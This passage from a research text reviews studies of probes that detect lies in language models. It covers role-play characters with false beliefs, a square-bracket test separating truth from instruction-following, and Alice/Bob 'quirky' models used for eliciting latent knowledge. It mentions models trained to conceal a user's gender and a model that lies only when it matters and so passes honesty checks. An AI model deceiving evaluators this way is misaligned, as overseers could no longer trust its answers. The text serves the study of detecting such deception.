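von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on role-play directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models. For each question, a model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but the false answers always followed a prompt that set up a character. A probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt.

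To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character's prompt. They also built tests in which the false answer has some other property that the true answer lacks. In one, the prompt is to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

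| What the probe was fitted on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Square-bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Everyday lies paired with true answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
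| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The next two stayed accurate, so an evaluator who had stopped there might have trusted them, but they did very badly on the square-bracket test. They seem to track whether an answer obeys its instructions, which usually coincides with truth because developers train models to be both obedient and honest. Only one earlier probe, which isn't in the table, passed the square-bracket test. However, it ranked answers backwards when each followed its own prompt, with an AUROC of 0.196.

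Von Klinski and colleagues fitted the new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Like rival trials, those questions separate truth from obedience to the prompt. They prepared the probe for the conflict in the square-bracket test, so its perfect score there is unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is stronger evidence, because the fitting data contained no characters. But other cues probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the square-bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt.

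These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. If the model is playing a flat-earther and answers "no" when asked whether the Earth is round, that counts as a lie, even though it fits the character. They chose this standard for safety, since a user receives the same false information whatever the reason for it. The standard is sensible for a filter, but a feature that tracks what the current character believes would fail their test even if it tracked those beliefs without error.

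### Alice, Bob and questions too hard to check

Developers would most like to use such probes on questions whose answers they can't check. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by fitting probes where labels are reliable and reading them where the model's outputs are unreliable. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Training eight models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 "quirky" models.

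The hardest test had three steps:

1. Fit a probe on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set.
2. Apply it to Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter.
3. Compare its scores with the correct answers, which the researchers know but the probe has never used.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

> (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average score of a probe that has learned Bob's errors, which was 0.53. The ceiling is the average score of a probe on Alice's hard questions with the correct labels, which was 0.87. The best type of probe reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling. When the questions weren't harder than those used for fitting, it recovered 89 per cent of the gap.

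This success was not guaranteed, by the aliasing argument. The correct answer and the model's output agree on Alice's questions, so a probe trained on them could have learned either, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. The probe usually followed the correct answer in middle layers but sometimes followed the output in later ones. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes similarly read the true bit in middle layers and reversed only in later ones. Perhaps the model first works out the answer, then converts it into its output in the last layers.

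If so, choosing the right layer could partly make up for what the labels can't do. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95 per cent of the best advantage at any layer. If the best AUROC on Alice's questions is 0.90, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule needs only Alice's data, but they adopted it partly because middle layers had done better on Bob's, so it may not suit every model. When von Klinski and colleagues used a similar rule, it gave layers 4 and 5 for two of the earlier probes, and they chose later layers by testing on a separate set of role-play examples.

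Bob's answers may not be lies, either. Some prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is the capital of a region, and an answer that reflects Bob's mistake is then arguably true. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can sometimes report what a model knows when its output is wrong, but much weaker evidence about models that try to mislead.

### Whether reliable cases are ideal conditions

Alice's easy questions look promising as C, the set of ideal conditions. The evaluator can check the answers, nothing pushes the model towards a false one, and she can describe the set without mentioning what any feature means. If a feature is active on all the true statements in C and none of the false ones, the formula implies that the feature represents truth.

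But it implies just as strongly that the feature represents what the model is about to say, what its instructions call for, or what an ordinary assistant would believe, since all of these agree when nothing goes wrong. Good light helps us tell a horse from a cow because it makes their differences visible, but honest, easy questions remove every difference between truth and the properties that usually accompany it, as if every horse picture in a collection, and no other picture, had a watermark.

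The remedy for watermarks was to include watermarked boats. For truth, the equivalent is to include questions whose answers the evaluator knows, in contexts that push the model towards false answers. Jayabahu's rival trials and von Klinski and colleagues' forced wrong answers are both examples. So C should contain cases with reliable labels, including some where the model's outputs are unreliable.

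Researchers also commonly use ideal conditions to establish what a model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers from the ordinary assistant, and Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This works well for facts that the model has no reason to hide, but it would give the wrong result for the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to conceal the user's gender, because those models deny knowing it even under ordinary conditions. A model that lies only when it matters could also pass as honest if evaluators asked only questions they thought it had no reason to lie about.

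A way to recognise unreliable cases would help, even without a complete description of the reliable ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, and it needed no examples of Bob's errors. An evaluator could treat an unusual pattern as a warning that she is using a probe outside the conditions in which she tested it, though the pattern doesn't show that an answer is false.

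Labelling a case for deception, unlike labelling it for truth, requires knowing what the model is trying to do as well as the right answer. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model should believe about its listener and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In Jayabahu's game, an evaluator could tell the model that the rival has already seen the secret bit. If the model still reports the opposite, it is probably following a rule about rivals, like the dog that goes on whining at a sceptical owner. If it stops, that is some evidence that it had been trying to mislead, although it might only have learned a more complicated rule.
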